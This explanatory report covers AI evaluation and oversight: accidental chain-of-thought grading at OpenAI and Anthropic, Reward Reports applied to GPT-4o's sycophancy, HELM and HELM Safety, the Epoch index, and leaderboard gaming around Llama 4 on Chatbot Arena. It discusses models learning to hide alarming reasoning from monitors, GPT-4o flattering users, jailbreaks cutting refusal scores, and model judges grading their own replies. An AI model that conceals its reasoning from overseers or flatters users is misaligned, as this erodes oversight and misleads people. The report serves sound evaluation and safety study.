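OpenAI disclosed its own accidental grading of models' reasoning by early May 2026. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, saw a draft of OpenAI's report and published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that language models acting as graders sometimes had access to the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

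OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking that the damage was small. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Second, a measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that this measure hadn't changed, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

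Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare behavior. If the model wrote something alarming in its reasoning in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader marked it down, that would be 15 episodes per million overall. This is far too few to move an average, but the model might still learn to stop writing it. Developers would then have lost evidence about the model without knowing it had existed. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at roughly 3%.

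Whether such a small pressure matters depends on how much training there was. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the affected grader's score only 1% of the time, which OpenAI's measurements couldn't rule out, 1.5 billion tokens would still have been affected, plausibly more than in almost any published experiment on the question. OpenAI left out the true amount because it is commercially sensitive, and the reviewer called it the most important fact missing from the post.

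OpenAI described experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning and saw little change in several of the reasoning's properties. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties that OpenAI had tested, but pointed out that others might change faster. It suggested that OpenAI also publish the average difference between the scores from graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would show roughly how much of the reward came from the reasoning, without revealing the size of the training run.

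The first draft of OpenAI's post lacked crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. Even so, the reviewer said the final post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Anthropic's August report also had an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, worked only from the report, so they couldn't have checked the percentages against training records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

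### How easily could Anthropic have caught it?

A few weeks earlier, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had been harsher about Anthropic. It pointed out that the April error was not the first. Anthropic had already reported a technical error in training Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because staff weren't clear about whether they wanted to avoid this. Redwood credited Anthropic for disclosing all three incidents and noted that the company's safety case didn't depend much on reading the model's reasoning. It also praised OpenAI, prematurely, for seemingly having avoided the problem.

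Redwood Research thought the main error should have taken little effort to find. Someone who read exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes, and knew to look for reasoning, would probably have spotted it. This is right for Mythos Preview. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that 100 random ones are all unaffected is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,200. At the later estimate of 5.1%, it is about 1 in 190.

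But Redwood also said that a few hours' work should have revealed the error in the earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's later figures make this doubtful for Opus. With 0.2% of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 would miss the problem 82% of the time, and a reviewer would need about 1,500 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it. Sampling a few episodes from every training environment would make more sense, since the error affected whole groups of environments rather than random episodes.

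Redwood's other suggestion is better still because it can be automated. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and calculates the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader has access to the reasoning. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would take one person a couple of weeks to build. Redwood was speculating from outside the company, but even ten times that much work would cost little compared with training a leading model.

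These cases show that written documentation can repeat a developer's mistaken beliefs about its own training. In a Reward Report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic would presumably have written that its graders did not see the chain of thought, because it believed this. The entry would have been wrong, even if it was clear and specific. An overseer should therefore ask for the result of a test like Redwood's as well as a description of the reward.

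Stopping accidental grading wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Redwood Research warned that models can pick up uninformative reasoning by imitating earlier models, or because training on final replies also changes how they reason, and that either effect might be larger than the effect of the leaks. Anthropic acknowledged a case of such imitation. Early in Mythos Preview's training, it used transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. As with the goblins, a reward can keep influencing models after the developer stops using it.

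### Testing the Reward Report on GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update is a fair test for Reward Reports because the format existed by 2023 and is meant to record the kind of change that caused the fault. The table shows what OpenAI, judging by its later disclosures, could truthfully have written in six of the entries before 24 April 2025.

| Entry | What OpenAI could have written | What a careful reader could have seen |
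|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | User votes are now part of the reward, and also help us decide whether to release | The trial can't catch a model that wins votes in the wrong way |
| Oversight metrics | We have no release test for sycophancy | Nobody is measuring the most likely side effect |
| Known failure modes | Models trained on approval may flatter people; we expect the primary reward to prevent this | The outcome depends on the balance between two rewards |
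| Reward details | The weights, or a statement that we tuned them until the results looked good | How far the balance has shifted, but only if there are numbers |
| Evaluation | Good test scores, a popular trial, and some testers who think the model feels off | A disagreement that needs explaining |
| Changelog | Added a vote reward, changed memory, added fresher data | Several changes at once, including a risky one |

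The first two entries would have helped most. A person filling in the performance metrics would have had to write "user votes" twice, once as part of the reward and once as a measure used outside it, and might well have stopped to think. For the oversight metrics, they would have needed a measure independent of votes. OpenAI had researchers working on closely related problems, so it could probably have built a rough test of sycophancy quickly.

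The entry on weights is less promising because it doesn't require numbers. Even with numbers, a reader might have missed the problem, because if rescaling reduced the primary reward's influence, the reward's stated weight would have stayed the same.

The template has an entry, not shown in the table, for the people whose role the system takes over. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. If it had written "friends and counsellors" in this entry, flattery might have looked like a safety problem much sooner. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have written this, since by its own account it hadn't fully recognised the change.

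The direction of the effect was foreseeable, since researchers had been writing for years about sycophancy in models trained on human approval, and OpenAI itself had discussed it. Nobody could have worked out the size of the effect from the entries alone. Each change had passed its own tests, the trouble seems to have come from the combination, and only a sycophancy test of the combined model could have shown how it behaved. At most, a good report could have supported a warning that this update was likely to make the model more agreeable and that OpenAI had no means of telling how much.

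In hindsight, that warning looks more decisive than it would have been. OpenAI says that votes are often a useful signal, and it is always trying new rewards. A conscientious writer would attach similar warnings to many updates that turn out fine, and readers would learn to skip them. Better predictions would help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion, according to the paper. If the method works on production models, a developer could estimate how much more flattery to expect and include that estimate in the entry on failure modes.

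OpenAI thought the update too subtle to announce, so it might not have thought it worth a new report either. If it had published one at launch, outsiders would have had about three days to study it before the company noticed the problem anyway. The report would have been most useful inside OpenAI in the week before release, when the testers had only a feeling to set against everyone else's figures. They could have pointed to the blank entry under oversight metrics and argued that the figures looked good partly because none of them measured what was bothering the testers. A regulator with access before the launch could have made the same argument.

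OpenAI has since written that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the launch, although its lawyers might have wanted to keep such information out of a report on the model's rewards and benchmark results.

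## HELM and the comparison of models on standard benchmarks

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o based on tests that it had chosen, run and interpreted itself. The other proposal that Casper and colleagues highlighted in 2023 was to compare models on standard benchmarks. Outsiders would do part of the testing by putting the same questions to every company's models and publishing the answers. Casper and colleagues cited the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

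Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, chose 16 core tests and searched earlier work for results on them. The average model had published results on 17.9% of the tests, or fewer than three. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test in common, and several commercial models had no public results.

### From a question to a score

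The Stanford team wanted to state what it was leaving out, measure more than accuracy, and test every model under the same conditions.

Earlier collections of benchmarks had mostly gathered existing datasets, so readers couldn't easily see what was missing. Liang and colleagues began by listing what they might test. They listed tasks, such as answering questions or summarising, as well as kinds of text, languages, and the qualities people want from a model. They then marked what they had covered. The first version of the benchmark left out languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and how well people and models work together. The list also has gaps because its tasks came from the programme of a research conference, and the team acknowledged that companies were already selling models for uses that researchers had hardly studied.

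In HELM, a scenario is a use of the model, represented by a list of test items with reference answers. The adaptation is the procedure that gets a general language model to attempt the items, and a metric is a calculation that turns the model's outputs into a score.

One scenario is the anatomy section of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. In one item, the model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The adaptation puts five other questions with their answers before this one in the prompt, gives each option a letter, and limits the model's output to a single token. If the model writes "D", the software matches the fourth option to the reference answer and marks the item correct.

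Repeating this for every anatomy question produces several scores. Liang and colleagues give these as an illustration:

| Metric | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.571 | The model answers 57.1% of the questions correctly |
| Calibration error | 0.221 | Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average |
| Robustness | 0.551 | It answers 55.1% correctly even in the worst case, after changes such as typos |
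| Fairness | 0.524 | It answers 52.4% correctly even in the worst case, after changes such as a switch of dialect |

To calculate the calibration error, the software sorts the answers into ten groups by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\,\big|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_k$ and $\mathrm{conf}_k$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A model that assigned 79% confidence to every answer but got only 57% right would have a calibration error of 0.22.

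HELM's other three metrics are bias, toxicity (offensive text) and efficiency. HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of its 16 core scenarios with its seven metrics. It also ran 26 other scenarios on particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

### What the 2022 comparison found

Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Ten were open, 17 were available through a restricted interface, and three were closed. The work took nearly 5,000 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. It raised the average share of core scenarios each model had been tested on to 96.0%.

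OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's model was in the top three for each, despite being less than a tenth the size of a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model were the only ones in the comparison tuned to follow instructions. Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022), in *Language Models are Changing AI*, concluded that tuning with human feedback was highly effective, but regretted that the companies' method "is not public knowledge".

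The conclusion was plausible, but the evidence for it was weaker than a comparison of 30 models might suggest. The companies behind the two tuned models had also made their own choices about data and pretraining, and the comparison couldn't separate the effects of those choices from the effects of tuning. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after tuning, though it could show only that the reward had helped, not what the reward consisted of.

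The results on BBQ, a test of social bias, show the value of using several metrics. Text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of the questions correctly, and the next best model only 48.4%. But when a question didn't give enough information to answer, the three most accurate models were also the only ones whose biases matched common social prejudices. A developer that published only the accuracy figure would have made its model appear to do well on bias.

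Some good average scores also fell sharply when the evaluation accounted for small changes to the text. The large Microsoft and NVIDIA model had the third-best score on questions about stories, 72.6%, but this fell to 38.9% with such changes.

The team also checked whether a model's skill at predicting text, the goal of pretraining, could replace all this testing. Across different families of models, that skill predicted accuracy on other tasks poorly. The result is only suggestive, because some but not all of the models had trained on the text collection used for this check.

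### What a shared comparison tells an overseer

Developers choose the tests and settings behind the results they publish, which can make models hard to compare. Stanford CRFM had this problem in September 2025, when it compared how well eleven models from five companies handled very long documents. One model had no published long-document results. Meta had reported results on a test that involves finding a planted sentence in a long text, but didn't specify which version it used. Google had used an internal version of another test, and outsiders couldn't obtain that version. Only OpenAI and a smaller company, Writer, had clearly used the same test.

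CRFM gave all eleven models the same five tasks and published every request and response. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.588. But no model scored above 0.256 on one task that a simple program could do. The task was to find a particular item in a long conversation, such as the second of several poems about tapirs, and copy it out. Amazon's Nova Lite scored 0.404 and the larger Nova Pro scored 0.392, a result that a company would be unlikely to advertise. With 100 questions per task, though, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is weak evidence that Nova Lite is better.

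The comparison didn't test Meta's claim that its models could take in 10 million tokens. CRFM limited inputs to about 128,000 words so that every model could attempt them.

Testing all models with the same prompt format also favours some of them, because the format that worked best varied from model to model. In 2022, Meta's model OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when each possible answer had its own prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when the options appeared together as in an exam.

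A simple shared prompt is a reasonable way to find out which of two models will serve ordinary users better. But an overseer judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to know the best the model can do, because a determined user will try many prompts. HELM's scores are more useful for comparing how well models serve ordinary users. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a late leaderboard, shows how far results under standard conditions can be from a model's best performance. CRFM switched off models' chains of thought where it could, and excluded models that can't answer without one.

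HELM was not designed to examine the reward. It treats a model only as something that takes in text and produces text, and Liang and colleagues excluded any quality that would require knowing how a developer built the model. None of their seven metrics measures flattery, so running the 2022 suite before the launch would probably not have revealed the fault in GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues also excluded qualities that depend on the system around the model, such as security. A product's filters can matter a great deal, as DeepSeek's safety tests of R1 showed, but a HELM score for the bare model does not reflect them.

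### HELM Safety and its judges

Stanford later split HELM into many leaderboards. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter test of general abilities. HELM Capabilities is a more recent leaderboard for the same purpose, and others cover fields such as medicine and finance. HELM publishes its questions as well as its results, which helps outsiders check the scores but also lets developers train on the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes models that researchers deliberately trained on HELM Lite's test questions.

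HELM's safety leaderboard is the most relevant to an overseer. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that companies had begun to report their models' abilities in fairly standard ways, but not their models' safety. They cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to test leading models by March 2024. Outside testing didn't always help the public either, since the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

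Kaiyom and colleagues ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models. One checks whether a model refuses obviously dangerous requests, and another whether it refuses harmless ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. HarmBench, the hardest of the five, contains 321 harmful requests. For nine models, the team also tried HarmBench with jailbreak text generated by a program. Scores fell by an average of 26%. Four of the nine show why this matters (a higher score means safer replies):

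| Model | HarmBench | HarmBench with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |

On HarmBench, Claude 3 Haiku looked safer than GPT-4o mini on plain requests but less safe under attack. A company could therefore report only the version of the benchmark that favored its model and truthfully claim to have beaten its rival.

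For four of the five benchmarks, two language models graded the replies, and HELM Safety used the average of their scores. Finding suitable judges was difficult because some models refused to grade harmful text. In the worst case the team examined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the replies. The team chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which were also among the 24 models under test, so each supplied half of the grade for its own replies. Comparing the two judges' scores for those replies would be an easy way to check for favouritism.

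Kaiyom and colleagues cautioned that the benchmarks cover too few risks for a high score to show that a model is safe, though a low score can expose a problem.

### The end of HELM's updates

According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers will maintain the software as well as they can, but nobody will add new evaluations to the leaderboards, so they will not cover the next generation of models. Anyone can still download HELM and run it on a current model. Reproducing the old results will get harder as companies withdraw older models.

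CRFM had already complicated the question of its independence by producing HELM Arabic with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. Nothing suggests that the results are wrong, and anyone can check them because CRFM publishes every request and response. But a regulator relying on a leaderboard would want to know who helped make it.

Other groups still compare models across developers. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, runs leaderboards and features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the prompts, but it means Scale needs new ones to test the same developer's next model. Epoch AI, a research group, collects results on many benchmarks and combines them into a single score.

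### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it can't rank weak models that all score near zero or strong ones that all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale. Google DeepMind funded the work, and some of its researchers took part. Epoch AI publishes the resulting scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

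The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. In its standard form, with a minimum score of zero, the formula is:

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $s_{m,b}$ is the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the known results, which in late 2025 covered about 200 models and 40 benchmarks.

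As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences matter, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. A new model was tested only on the harder one and scored 60%.

| Model | Capability | Easier benchmark (invented) | Harder benchmark (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
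| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 73% | 27% |
| New model (invented) | 164 | 92% (predicted) | 60% (measured) |

Solving the formula for $C$ places the new model on the index. A score of 60% means that $0.1 \times (C - 160) = \log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so $C$ is about 164. The formula then predicts a score of 92% on the easier benchmark. The index can therefore compare models that have no test in common, such as T5 and Anthropic's early model.

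A high score can also be uninformative. On the easier benchmark in this example, a rise in capability from 135 to 145 adds about 24 percentage points to the score, while a rise from 170 to 180 adds only 3.

Ho and colleagues admit that describing a model with one number is a simplification, though there is some support for it. Stanford CRFM found that models' rankings on long documents had a correlation of 0.90 with their rankings for general abilities. In June 2025 it also described fitting a simpler formula of the same kind to the answers of 183 models to more than 78,000 HELM questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer that were not used in the fitting, the formula rated the correct one as more likely to be right 83% of the time. That is much better than chance, but general ability still leaves plenty unexplained. Two models with the same index score could differ a lot in their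 knowledge of biology or in how often they refuse dangerous requests.

The index is good for following trends. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year after its release in 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for even a third as long.

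The index is less suitable for deciding close cases. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily have been reversed. A model's score can also change after its release, because each new result affects the fit. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in another. If a rule applied to every model above a certain score, even a change that small could move an old model across the threshold. Anthropic also has a version of the index.

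Epoch AI's method is cheap because it combines existing results instead of running new tests, but those results may come from different prompts and settings. Ho and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest building tools to make scores properly comparable. HELM avoided the problem by running every test itself, which is expensive, but it stopped doing so in June 2026.

### Standards for reporting results

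If nobody tests all models in the same way, readers need to know how each result came about. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), from a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, sets out a common format for recording results from leaderboards, papers and test software. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design and about 110 more commented informally. The cases in this table show why each part of a record is needed:

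| What a record contains | A case where it matters |
|---|---|
| Who ran the evaluation | Arabic.AI helped to produce the leaderboard that its model tops |
| Which model they tested | Epoch AI lists three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with scores from 142.5 to 146.2 |
| The settings for generating answers | CRFM switched off reasoning for its Arabic tests |
| How they calculated the metrics | Two of the models in HELM Safety graded their own replies |
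| The individual answers, where available | A reader can look for replies that a judge graded wrongly |

The last item, the individual answers, is the most valuable for checking a score and the easiest to leave out, since it is optional. Without these answers, an outsider cannot grade them again and has to trust the total or repeat the test.

Some model answers are too dangerous to publish, such as a model's best attempt at explaining how to make a biological weapon. Outsiders also can't easily run the tests that elicit such answers, so they depend heavily on the developer's description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports. Its three lead authors each independently extended a co-author's earlier checklist, adding details whose absence had made recent reports hard to interpret. They then revised the result with comments from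 specialists in testing, misuse and transparency.

A reviewer using STREAM gives a report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. The grades for individual criteria are more informative than the total, because a report that partly satisfies every criterion gets 50%, and so does one that fully satisfies half of them and leaves out the information for the other half. The second report might omit the one fact a reader needs to judge the danger.

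*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports that leading developers published in spring 2025. The researchers also wanted to learn which of STREAM's recommendations developers would find hard to follow. All three reports came out before the standard, so their grades reflect normal practice at the time, not a failure to comply. Grading the same developers' 2026 reports would show whether the standard has changed what they write.

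## Llama 4, Chatbot Arena and the limits of benchmark scores

Even a careful record of a test is little use to people who receive a different model from the one tested. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two models gave the better answer. That was above GPT-4o's score and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

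Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it released. When the site's operators tested the released version, it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, and notes that most of these had been out for some time.

The operators also published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

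Meta partly disclosed the difference by using the word "experimental", but it gave no Arena score for the released version, so readers couldn't tell how much the difference mattered. The released model was respectable by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in the group's capabilities index at the time. People who chose it because of the experimental version's Arena score of 1417 would still have been misled.

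### How votes become a rating

LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. The site later became a company, LMArena, which is now called Arena.

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the voters, notes that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

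Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. LMSYS therefore began with Elo, the rating system used in chess, which updates after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. Most language models don't improve between games as chess players do, and LMSYS had all the votes in one place, so it could fit every rating at once. On the chess scale, the formula is:

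$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings. Arena chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. If two models are compared only with each other and A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, with no ties, A's rating will be $400 \log_{10}(640/360)$, or about 100 points, above B's. As with reward models, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Arena adds 1,000 to every rating just to make them look like chess ratings.

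A reward model scores a single reply, while an Arena rating covers a language model's replies to whatever visitors asked. Apart from that difference, a lead of 1 point in a reward model corresponds to about 174 Arena points.

### The same preference as target and test

An Arena vote has the same form as the comparisons used in RLHF, and LMArena shares some of its votes with developers. Its rules of 27 May 2025 allowed it to give the developer of an unreleased model up to 20% of the votes from that model's tests. A developer could fit a reward model to these votes, train a policy against it, and submit the trained model to the same pool of voters. A high score would then show that the training had worked, but not that the voters' preferences were a good training target. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4o when it rewarded the model for users' approval and then relied on users' approval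 to evaluate it.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is evidence that voters' preferences have some value. But voters also respond to presentation. In 2024, when Arena adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The adjustment adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a model gets less credit for contests it wins by writing more or using more headings. This works for features that a computer can count, but adjusting for flattery would be much harder.

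### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A developer can also suit the voters' taste without any training, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing many versions in private. The study drew on records of about 2 million contests and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study because they suspected the site was showing one of those models too rarely.

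Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results privately. In March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, and no university lab had any.

Access to data was uneven too. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it. Developers whose models ran on other companies' servers often had to use public data or ask for 20% of the data about their own models. The site also showed some models far more often than others. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests on their busiest days, against 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all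 the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

To find out how much Arena data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere language model three times, changing only the proportion of that data in the training set. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

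| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a weak check because practice at open-ended conversation is unlikely to teach a model much about subjects such as anatomy. Conversations with a different group of users would have been a better comparison. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment can't show how much a model's rating on the site would rise. This is fair, although ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's rankings.

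### How choosing the best variant raises the score

Suppose a developer submits several variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ a little, because different people vote on different prompts. If a variant plays $n$ contests against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, and there are no ties, its standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

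The standard error of a variant's score is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. Suppose a developer tests several variants, releases the highest-scoring one and never mentions the others. On average, its score will be too high by the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there were variants, which is 0.56 for two variants and 2.0 for 27.

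| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement, 1,000 votes each | Average overstatement, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead implies winning only 53% of contests, but on a crowded leaderboard it can still move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

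In its reply to the paper, Arena said that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. This is correct, since the formula above implies that two identical copies with 1,000 votes each would end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't address the criticism, because a developer that can keep the lower score private can present a higher score that is due to noise as an achievement.

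Arena has the better case on the size of the effect, however. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table, which ignores ties.

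Arena also argued that the effect disappears as new people vote on the released model. This is true of the part of the effect that comes from luck. If the leaderboard combines 1,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a lucky overstatement of 22 points shrinks to about 7.

Fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 votes each, the winner's first score would be about 46 points above the average variant's true rating. About 11 of those points would be luck and would disappear with fresh votes, while the other 35 would reflect extra appeal to voters. Arena says that helping developers find their best models is a good thing, which is true to the extent that the model voters like best is the best one.

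In LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a plain Bradley-Terry fit to data released in July 2025 still ranks the experimental Maverick ninth, so luck can't explain much of what happened with Llama 4. Voters seem to have liked the experimental version, which Meta had designed to appeal to them, but the released model didn't have the same appeal.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its contests, while the paper had implied 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' published version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

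They disagreed more seriously about fairness. Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues believed only some developers had known about the option. Even if everyone had known, a company that can afford to make 27 versions of a model would benefit more than a university group with one.

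Arena also said that it published scores only for the models that companies released, to prevent companies from reporting the highest score they had received in testing. This reply disappointed Willison because it didn't address the main point. A company can see all the scores before choosing which model to release, so publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent it from picking the model with the highest score.

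Several rules have changed since then. In May 2025, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a similar tag has applied since September 2025 to any model tested anonymously before release. The site now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it had effectively stopped showing 205 models, though only 47 were officially retired. This mattered because visitors' questions change, so a model retired early keeps a rating it earned on different questions. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

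Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, directly address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a public score for a model tested on Arena before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two models differ, Arena will remove the score until it can test the released one.

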